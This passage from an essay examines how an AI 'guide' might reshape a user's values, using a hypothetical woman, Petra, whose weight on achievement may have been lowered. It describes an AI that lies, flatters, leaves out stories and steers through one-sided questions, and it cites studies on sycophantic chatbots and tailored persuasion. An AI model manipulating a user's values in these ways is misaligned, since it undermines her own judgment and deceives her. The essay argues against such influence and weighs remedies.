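Telling Petra the truth may be enough to remedy a lie if her new weights depend on the false claim. General warnings seem to do much less, judging by research that put labels on flattering chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* suggests one explanation, which is that a label changes how people assess the chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which the labels did not detectably reduce.

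Noticing an influence may not be enough either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people moved their rankings closer to an AI's when the AI tailored its argument to their situation. They reported feeling more influenced, yet their opinion of the AI didn't detectably change. After a year with Petra, a guide can tailor its arguments to her very closely. She would benefit more from a record of what she cared about in January, what the guide told her in March, and which stories it left out.

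She could also spend a month away from the guide with her diaries and the Hungarian novel. If the weight she gives achievement climbs back to 0.6, the guide was probably holding it down. If it stays at 0.3, that is weaker evidence that the guide's influence was good, because the effects of a sound argument and a thorough trick would both last a month.

Other people can bring standards the guide didn't supply, which a month alone cannot do. Petra's old colleague might ask why she has started to call ambition "striving" in that tone of voice. He can help even if he is no wiser or more honest than the guide, as long as he is wrong about different things. A second AI system may not be, since, as Koralus points out, models that have learned from the same data can be highly correlated. Koralus also observes that when a system influences each person differently, people have no shared experience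 to compare. Petra's colleague may use the same guide and find that it encourages his own ambitions, so she would have to show him her conversations.

Keeping changes reversible helps with the project more than with the standards. Petra can try the garden for three months and keep her dictionaries, which fits Kanwal and Tran's remaining constraint, that a system unsure of what someone wants should preserve her options. But with reversed weights she won't want to go back, so having the option won't help her. Asking her again every year doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a system on people's latest preferences, because someone the system has already changed may ask to stay as she is. It would help more if Petra wrote down what she valued and why before she started, and gave the page to a friend. The page shouldn't bind her, because people are entitled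 to outgrow their old reasons, but it would let her argue with those reasons as she first wrote them rather than as the guide summarizes them.

Koralus would change what the guide does. He thinks AI should help people inquire instead of steering them towards answers, and his model is a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that a student encounters the main questions about a subject, but doesn't try to win her over to his own views. She may finish the course without knowing what he believes, and may reasonably disagree with him. Koralus argues that a conclusion can be her own even if someone else raised the question that led to it. Suppose she believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and someone asks her about a person who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. She may well give up her definition, and if she does, she is using her own judgment, even though someone else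 thought of the example.

The goal is a judgement that would survive an appropriate range of further questions. For Petra, these might include whether she enjoyed achievement or only feared failure, and what she would like to have finished by seventy. This standard is close to Dworkin's idea of promoting reflection, and it would rule out the lying guide at once.

Questions can steer too, as Koralus recognises when he says that a sophist may superficially resemble a philosopher. A guide that asked Petra ten questions about tiredness and none about pride would lead her to the garden without asserting anything. Koralus therefore requires the system itself to seek the truth, and wants users to control their own systems and choose among competing ones. He also wants the range of questions to come from communities of inquirers, whose sense of what one ought to ask develops over time. This last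 requirement helps Petra most, because she could compare the guide's questions with a list the guide did not write. But she would still answer by her own standards, so if the guide has already changed them, the best question to ask her is what her old colleague would say.
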